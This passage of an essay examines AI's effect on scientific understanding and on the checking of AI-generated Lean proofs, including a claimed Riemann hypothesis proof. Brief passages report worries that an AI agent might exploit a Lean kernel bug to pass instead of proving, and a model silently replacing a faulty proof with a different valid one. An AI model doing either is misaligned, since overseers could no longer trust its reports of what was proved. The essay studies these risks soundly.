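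These experiments measured what people thought of their scores, though, not whether they thought they understood the answers. Someone who trusts a wrong answer from ChatGPT on a logic problem has overestimated ChatGPT, but may have no opinion about whether they could explain the answer. People also misjudge their scores without AI. The weakest performers usually overestimate theirs the most, but this difference between weak and strong performers disappeared when people used ChatGPT.

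*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closer to testing the illusion of explanatory depth. Twenty-eight people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, with and without reading the model's explanation of its earlier answer. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Similarly, Michael Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases. A separate problem is that an explanation can be persuasive without reporting what produced the answer. Both studies concern people's understanding of an AI system, and a scientist who misunderstands a model could still understand the phenomenon it predicts.

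*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared what people thought they understood with what they could show they understood. In the study, 85 people, mostly students, used a chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, in one order or the other. One group used an ordinary chatbot. The others used versions designed to make people think harder, for example by giving hints or encouraging users to explain things to themselves.

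Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their explanations. Users of the self-explanation version rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36, though the difference in grades could have been chance. On the puzzle, the ordinary chatbot's users averaged 1.40 out of 4, and the group with hints did significantly better. Every group used AI, so the study can't show whether a chatbot is worse than a textbook. It does suggest that the size of the illusion depends on how people use the chatbot, so Messeri and Crockett seem somewhat too pessimistic about technical fixes.

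### Does it reduce what people learn?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a software library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone could search the web, and then took a quiz without AI.

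The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI system's work. The AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

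Errors may explain much of the difference in learning. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out their causes, while the median AI user ran into one. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check whether they have understood.

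How the programmers used AI seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and found six patterns. The four people who let the assistant write all the code finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The highest average, 86%, came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the last pattern is relevant to machine-made discoveries because it suggests that people can receive a finished answer first and understand it afterwards if they put in the effort.

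In the experiment, the AI group reported learning less than the other group, and some of its members said they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding. These programmers lost some understanding and seem to have known it, so the result does not support the idea that AI users think they have learned more.

FutureEd describes a randomised experiment in which high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without AI. According to the summary by Fernandes and colleagues, the AI users did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the later exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that students who had practised with unrestricted access to AI didn't recognise that their exam performance had suffered.

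The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin's programmers rated their learning after a detailed quiz on the library. The quiz had probably shown them what they didn't know, much as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. If so, AI users may be able to correct an illusion of understanding fairly easily by testing themselves, but only if they think to do so.

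The evidence from these experiments is stronger for people learning less when AI does the work for them than for AI giving them illusions of understanding. Both effects may be different with newer AI systems, because the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which can do a whole task with less human involvement, but they did not test this.

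### Are scientists different?

The people in these experiments were students, online volunteers and programmers, working on problems that someone else had chosen and that most of them would never need again. A working scientist has years of training, usually cares about the answer, and has colleagues who ask difficult questions. Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether expertise in a subject protects people from illusions about it.

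Some of their evidence does concern working scientists. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers in many fields had made overoptimistic claims based on machine learning. A common cause was leakage, in which information about the correct answers gets into the data used to train a model, making the model look more accurate than it is. This shows that trained researchers can trust a model too much, but not that they overestimate their understanding of the phenomena it predicts.

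Scientists are probably most at risk when they use AI outside their own field, because they may not know enough to notice that a result is too good to be true. This weakens a common argument for AI, that it widens what one person can explore. A chemist can now run an analysis that once required a statistician, but the project may then have nobody who knows when the analysis fails.

Some experts have been frank about what they don't understand, as Buzzard was about the Riemann proof. But that result was prominent, and many experts were examining it. Illusions of understanding seem more likely in routine work, where a scientist gets a plausible answer from an AI tool and moves on.

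### Has AI narrowed research?

The predicted monoculture of knowing should show up in the scientific literature. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for it in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and it flagged 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. Their definition of AI includes everything from the statistical learning methods of the 1980s to today's language models.

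Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers per year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These figures exaggerate AI's effect on careers, because scientists count as AI users if they have published at least one paper that used AI, and those who publish more have more chances to qualify.

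Hao and colleagues partly corrected for this by matching scientists who first used AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations and published 10% more papers than their matches, a far smaller advantage than the raw comparison suggests.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that turns the text of each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Within each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random. For each sample they found the average position, *c*, and then the distance from *c* to the farthest paper. They call this distance the sample's "knowledge extent":

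knowledge extent = the largest value of |*p* − *c*|, where *p* is the position of a paper in the sample

Across 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The extent of AI papers was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues also measured how much scientists who build on the same paper engage with one another's work. They took every pair of papers citing the same original and calculated the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. This share was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. Xu told Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, that when a paper like AlphaFold attracts everyone's attention, researchers think only about building on it before their rivals do. People working this way may unknowingly repeat one another's work.

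### What the publication data cannot show

Hao and colleagues' measurement doesn't establish their claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI to science without it. Adding a narrow group of papers to the literature doesn't narrow the rest. AI would shrink the range of science only if it drew researchers away from other topics. The career advantages of using AI make that plausible, but fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the overall effect so far can't be very large.

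The comparison may also be slightly unfair to AI. Papers that share a method tend to share vocabulary, which could bring them closer together in a space built from their text, even if they study different things. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy, would help show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

Another objection is that AI research clusters where there are data to analyse. Hao and colleagues did find that topics whose papers mention data more often also have a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.43 since 2023. But when they sorted topics into ten levels by how often their papers mentioned data, AI papers still covered less ground within each level. The supply of data therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.

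Messeri and Crockett could accept the point about data, since they argue that scientists will drift towards questions that suit AI. The point matters more for deciding how to respond. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin told Zhao that pushing scientists away from data-heavy methods won't improve science, and that it would be better to build data sets in the fields that lack them. This would help with questions that could have data but don't yet, but it would help less with those that scientists can't usefully turn into data, which are the ones Messeri and Crockett most expect scientists to neglect as they adopt AI.

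It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range of topics does. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the breadth of a subfield and how often other papers cite its work or how much that work breaks with earlier research. They take this to mean that variety does not harm a field. But the result also doesn't show that variety helps, and the argument about monocultures depends on that. The papers that cite an AI paper also cover a range of topics about 3.5% wider than those that cite other papers. So individual AI papers seem to lead to work on a wide range of subjects, even though AI papers as a group are more tightly clustered.

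Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that their method misses AI use that authors don't mention in a title or abstract. This second problem is growing, because scientists who use a language model to write code or choose a hypothesis may not say so there. The results for papers published since 2023 are in the same direction as the earlier ones, but the researchers call them preliminary. Messeri told Zhao that AI is "a tool that benefits individuals but destroys science", a claim that goes well beyond these findings.

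The data come from working scientists, unlike those from the psychology experiments, but they record what scientists published, not what they believed. Hao and colleagues found evidence of a narrower range of research, but an illusion of exploratory breadth also requires a false belief about that range. One way to test for the belief would be to survey scientists and ask them to estimate the range of research in their own field.

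AI can widen some searches, as it did for gravitational-wave detectors. The program that designed the detectors searched far more thoroughly than people could, but only among layouts that fitted the grid its makers had given it. Anyone who mistook that grid for the whole range of possible detectors would have had the illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe.

### Do AI tools bring a point of view?

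The illusion of objectivity has the least direct evidence. Messeri and Crockett quote researchers who expect AI to be less biased than people or to represent a wide range of human experience. But the quotes come from publications about AI's potential, which enthusiasts are more likely to write, so they don't show how common the belief is among scientists who use AI without writing about it.

Messeri and Crockett have more evidence that variety among scientists is valuable. They cite studies in which groups of people who think differently solved problems better, and others in which teams with a mix of ethnic backgrounds or genders received more citations. The citation studies are weaker support, since successful laboratories may find it easier to recruit widely and citations do not measure understanding. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a Yale press release, Crockett says that replacing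 diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo recent progress in bringing more perspectives into science.

Consistent with this concern, Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI had 1.33 (19%) fewer authors on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. If AI is replacing junior scientists, fewer people are taking part in each project and fewer beginners are learning how to do research. But the study does not show that AI caused the difference, and we can't tell from team size alone whether the smaller teams were less varied.

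The perspective built into a tool matters more in some subjects than in others. A language model used in place of survey volunteers can misrepresent whole groups of people, and a psychologist who trusts it may never find out. In mathematics, the interests of AI companies may influence which theorems their systems are used to prove, but who built the system does not affect whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it.

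## Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody has understood

Mathematicians can be certain of a theorem that nobody understands only if they know exactly what Lean has checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the product of two odd numbers is odd. They first write the statement in Lean's language, using a library's definitions of terms such as "odd". In the proof, they tell Lean to write the factors as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, supply 2ab + a + b as the number that shows the product is odd, and call a built-in routine to do the algebra.

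When they compile the file, Lean expands these short instructions into a complete argument built from basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole argument. The algebra routine is complicated and might contain a mistake, but the kernel would reject a faulty step wherever it came from. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the much larger collection of tools around it. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the system's chief architect, lists this small kernel among its main features, along with the option to export a proof and check it with other programs.

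The kernel's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that it has the right type. Mathematicians usually work in set theory, but Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that each system can be translated into the other if we add axioms about very large infinite sets to set theory.

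Most proofs build on earlier results. A new proof in Lean can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has more than 700 contributors.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. A team led by Hales spent about 20 person-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. AI systems now do much of this work by autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete formal proof of that theorem. Mathematicians already understood the argument, which Andrew Wiles had completed in the 1990s. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, they did not already have an argument they understood.

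### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann proof

A Lean proof can compile and still not show what its makers say it shows. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
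4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain them. Alpöge said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the text is about 60,000 pages long.

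**The statement.** Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. The statement still compiles because it is well formed. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon be found. A mistake that made a statement too weak would be more dangerous, because the proof would still go through.

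OpenAI's October release of several hundred papers included 290 theorems with Lean code, but Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

The first question was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathematicians already knew about the zeros at the negative even integers. The statement excludes 1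 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must return a value for every input. A number theorist can compare this statement with a textbook in a minute, and experts had already vetted the definition of the zeta function it uses.

Answering the second question, whether the proof compiles, can take a very large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile the Riemann proof independently, shortly before noon on the day of its release. Dozens of people had compiled it by the next day.

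Code can also compile when its writer has assumed the hard part of the proof, either by adding a new axiom or by filling a gap with a placeholder called "sorry". In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) therefore lists every axiom that the result depends on, and finds only Lean's three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets them treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

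Lean is also a programming language, and code can redefine a symbol so that a difficult statement becomes trivially true. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and both found a match.

Lean's kernel is small but can still have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

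The main safeguard is to check the same proof with several programs written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used an independent checker called nanoda to recheck all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the results depend, and it found no errors. Breitner had just created another checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The version of con-leche then bundled with Lean could not process one definition in the Riemann proof, but Sutherland ran a newer version that accepted everything in a little over three minutes. Both checkers read an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

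On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour. Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for a large family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The remaining assumptions, such as the consistency of set theory, are ones mathematicians already make elsewhere.

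### What the checks leave unanswered

The kernel checks the central idea of a proof in the same way as a routine rearrangement of a sum, so its output doesn't help find the few declarations, out of nearly one and a half million, that a number theorist would most want to learn from. People can run these checks without understanding the mathematics. McBurnett checked that all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release were internally consistent, but says he did not understand any of them.

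Formal proofs make it easier to locate the difficult part of an argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces the difficulty to one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. Lean can take this estimate as an assumption and check that the rest of the argument follows from it. Physicists similarly isolated the effect of one part of a machine-designed gravitational-wave detector. But people also need to know why the estimate holds, and its proof uses much advanced number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he drafted with AI within two days of the release, still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses to reach the estimate.

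Mathematicians also don't know what else the ideas would prove. Lean users can list every assumption behind the theorem, but the list doesn't show which assumptions are essential and which merely reflect the route Claude took. Alpöge expects the method to settle a still more general version of the hypothesis. To judge whether it will, mathematicians need to know which properties of the zeta function the method needs. Few of them doubted the hypothesis, and they wanted a proof in large part to learn things like this. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all".

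The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and thinks he won't know they are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. He is right that most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are relying on those who ran the checks. However, anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat the checks, whereas an expert's judgement that a proof is correct is much harder to reproduce.

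### When the code and the written proof disagree

Many AI-made results come with both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is valid, though readers may assume it does.

Their simplest example is the claim that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof of it. The proof relies on factoring the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative on this range. The factorisation is wrong, since *p*(0) = 1 but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

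They asked the model to write this argument as Lean code that compiles. The model returned a valid proof, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The claim follows because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

The request was slightly unfair, because a faithful translation of a wrong proof can't compile. The best response would have been to point out the mistake. But developers often set up autoformalisation in a similar way. The AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem counts as a success. If the written argument has an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that argument.

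A mismatch can occur even when the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also gave the model a correct proof about matrices, and it returned a different, also correct proof that skipped an unnecessary step.

They found more serious mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers. One concerns an equation of the form *N*φ = *F*, where *N* takes a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. The paper and the Lean code both show that if *F* and enough of its derivatives are bounded, then so are φ and its first *m* derivatives. But the paper requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean theorem requires *m* + 5.

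The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break *F* into waves of different frequencies. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most about 1/*k*^(*m*+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by *k*, and taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by *k^m*, which leaves about 1/*k*³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative, so its terms are about 1/*k*⁴, and their sum is also finite.

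The written estimate therefore appears to be correct, and the extra derivative does not weaken OpenAI's final theorem, since *F* is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found another place where the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a substantially different argument. They say that OpenAI's written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other written proof, not that it is wrong.

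Translation errors have been much worse elsewhere. Hales counts Meta's project to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks among the milestones of 2026, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results and disagreed. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a user who examined them could not find one without a fatal error. The project relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether its translations were faithful.

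### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarise as showing that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Their argument starts with an infinite list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For each polynomial *p* on the list, an imaginary textbook defines *n\** as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x_k*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x_k*. It then defines *r* = 1/(*n\** + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This identity holds for every number, so the statement looks easy to translate.

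However, the remark makes sense only if *n\** exists. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 give a solution for every *n*, so the set of *n* without a solution is empty, and neither *n\** nor *r* exists. A careless translation into Lean still compiles, because Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes *n\** equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean confirms the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

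To avoid this, a translator has to find out whether *n\** exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if there are at least nine unknowns *x*, no program can do so for every polynomial on the list, even with help from a device that solves the halting problem. The device could settle whether there is a solution for any given *n*, because a program that searches for a solution halts only if it finds one. A translator that used the device to check *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually reach *n\** if it existed, but would otherwise go on forever without being able to report that *n\** does not exist. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

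This result concerns the worst case and does not rule out checking a particular paper. It shows that no single program can give the right answer for every polynomial on an infinite list, but anyone can settle the case of *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* in one line. Mathematicians also normally prove that the objects they define exist. If a paper omits such a proof, a careful translator can stop and report a gap, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that translators must sometimes admit they don't know. Similar theorems show that no program can decide every mathematical statement, yet people and AI systems still prove new results.

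The Navier–Stokes comparison is better evidence of how hard it is to check a translation in practice. Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the written proof with the code by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra Ultra described the extra derivative in less than four minutes, although they had told it which part of the paper to examine. AI systems can evidently help find mismatches, but the failure of Meta's checks is a reason not to rely on AI alone.

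The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version for the code to contradict, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. People who now write explanations of the proof have to show that their accounts are correct, because the Lean certificate doesn't establish this.

### What formal checking finds in human proofs

Formal checking can also reveal mistakes and gaps in proofs written by people. According to lecture notes from MIT, someone has to prove conditions that a mathematician would accept without proof on paper, which can expose hidden assumptions.

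The classification of finite simple groups catalogues the building blocks of symmetry, and its human proof once had a large gap. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the "quasithin" case was unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing argument in 2004. A complete formal proof cannot contain such a gap. In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI system had produced a formal proof of the whole classification.

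Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions behind the formal statement of the classification. The file that contains the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of these hold the crucial definitions, including those of all the "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families in the catalogue. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group out of the catalogue, the theorem would have been false and no proof could have succeeded. The proof is weaker evidence against other mistakes. With a spurious extra entry, for example, the catalogue would still contain every real group, so the theorem would still be true.

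A proof that people can read may be less reliable than one they can't. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying the draft for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

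Formalising a proof can also help people understand it. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his about which he had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an "assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Commelin's team had a written proof to start from, whereas readers of the Riemann proof had to begin with the code.

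## Turning a machine-made proof into an explanation

After a program has confirmed a proof, someone still has to work out the ideas in it, write them up and get other mathematicians to use them. Terence Tao calls this work "digestion", and in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) he expects it to fall behind as AI systems produce more proofs than people can absorb.

### Tao's five stages

Tao starts from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and looks for ways to meet it without advancing mathematics. Each time he finds one, he adds a stage. He ends up with five:

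1. Generation: a person or an AI system finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or programs establish that the proof is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes an account that other mathematicians can follow.
4. Publication: editors and referees accept the result, and other mathematicians begin to use it.
5. Canonicalisation: the field works the result into its standard theory and textbooks.

Rewarding proofs just for being generated would reward wrong ones too, and mathematicians already receive many wrong proofs, often claiming to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Verification removes the wrong ones but can still leave a proof that nobody can explain. Tao wrote in August that this might soon happen with a major result, and it happened in November.

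Authors can encourage other people to accept a result by writing well and describing their false starts, but Tao thinks they can't complete this fourth stage alone, however good their tools are. The fifth stage is even slower. Mathematicians restate the theorem in its natural generality, connect it with neighbouring results and give it the "right proof rather than its first proof". Tao regards this as the most valuable stage, partly because many applications become possible only afterwards. AI systems depend on it too, since they learned mathematics from theories that people had already tidied up.

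In the past, a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique along the way, then taught it to students and wrote about it. The profession could therefore reward people for being first to prove a theorem and get most of the other stages as a by-product. Tao doubts this will continue. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. One of his reasons is that generative AI is good at producing work that looks satisfactory but isn't. That matters less for proofs in Lean, which rejects arguments that only look right. His other reason is that AI companies gain from achievements they can advertise, and solving a famous problem is much easier to advertise than helping people understand it.

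### Where proofs pile up

OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 377 results. Most came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. An expert refereeing one result a week would need more than seven years to finish, and no single expert could cover all the subjects.

Tao expects a queue to form before every stage after the first. Some queues already exist. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. In a substantial number of cases no expert has offered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters have said they aren't qualified to judge their own. Programs such as Lean can shorten this first queue, but then verified proofs will wait for someone to write them up, and the write-ups will wait for volunteer referees. Tao calls this a shift from "proof scarcity"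 to "proof abundance". He points out that journals, prizes and hiring rules all assume scarcity, and that refereeing was under strain before AI.

AI can also speed up refereeing. McBurnett reports that by the end of November, about ninety people and their coding agents had translated Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and shown that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. No journal works that fast, but these people volunteered because the paper was about the most famous problem in mathematics, and most of OpenAI's 377 results will not attract so many volunteers.

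Not every proof needs to go through all five stages, since most theorems proved by people never reach a textbook either. Choosing which ones deserve the effort is hard, because somebody has to understand a proof at least roughly to tell whether it contains a useful idea. Tao suggests journals could use AI to filter out papers with poor verification, missing credit or incoherent writing. This would save experts' time, but he does not think it could replace human referees.

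### Prose that is too smooth

Tao says current AI systems write with almost flawless grammar and formatting, but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new and interesting ones. He also says they tend not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. Alpöge gave an extreme example from the long written version of the Riemann proof, whose first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2.

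Better models will probably fix much of this, but Tao also worries about a problem that could get worse as the writing improves. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls these signs "natural friction", and they show readers where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text can remove them along with the typos, so the hardest step looks as easy as the routine ones and the proof, though pleasant to read, is difficult to learn from.

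Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which he covered in notes when he was younger and very frustrated. He struggled through Bourgain's papers, came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually sought the papers out. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and other people may have given up. Still, the idea fits the experiment described earlier, in which programmers who had to fix their own errors seemed to learn more than those who let an AI assistant write the code. This doesn't mean that proofs should be badly written. An author could tell readers directly which step is hard and why, and so could an AI system if it can identify what people find hard.

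The First Proof project asked experts to referee AI-written proofs for both correctness and exposition. For its second batch, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. The project tested four AI systems, using models publicly available by 28 May 2026. According to Tao, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning that referees considered a solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

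These results suggest that AI systems can already write some research proofs to roughly the standard of a publishable paper. But a problem counts towards the seven if any of the four systems passed, so no single system may have passed all seven. A pass also doesn't show how much a reader would learn, because a referee can approve a proof that is correct and complete but too polished to teach the reader much. And each problem came from someone who already knew a solution, unlike the Riemann hypothesis.

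### Why the Riemann proof had no paper

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed it with two other new results, in order of how well people had digested them. All three involved Alpöge and heavy use of AI. The first shows that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time even when no outside force acts on the fluid. It came with both a human-readable proof and a Lean version.

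The second result does the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper was rough, but experts could recognise the strategy, and many had expected a proof of this kind. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as Lean code.

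Alpöge said he published only the code because posting a huge document that nobody could read would have been inappropriate. He admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and promised to learn it and write a proper account. Tao thought it would help to have a human author to ask. Alpöge can help with the overall plan, which he knows well, but he said he was paraphrasing Claude's summaries in the parts that relied on its expertise.

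News coverage focused on Alpöge's joke about 250,000 pages, and he apologised for it within days. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he also called his code full of rubbish but did not withdraw the result. According to the Chinese news report *Claude研究黎曼猜想引争议，数学家澄清“25万页证明”是玩笑且未撤回结论* (凤凰网, 2026), he had to post again to explain that he meant the code was untidy, not that the proof was faulty. He also regretted saying too little about the mathematical ideas, which left people to talk about page counts.

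### Shortening it

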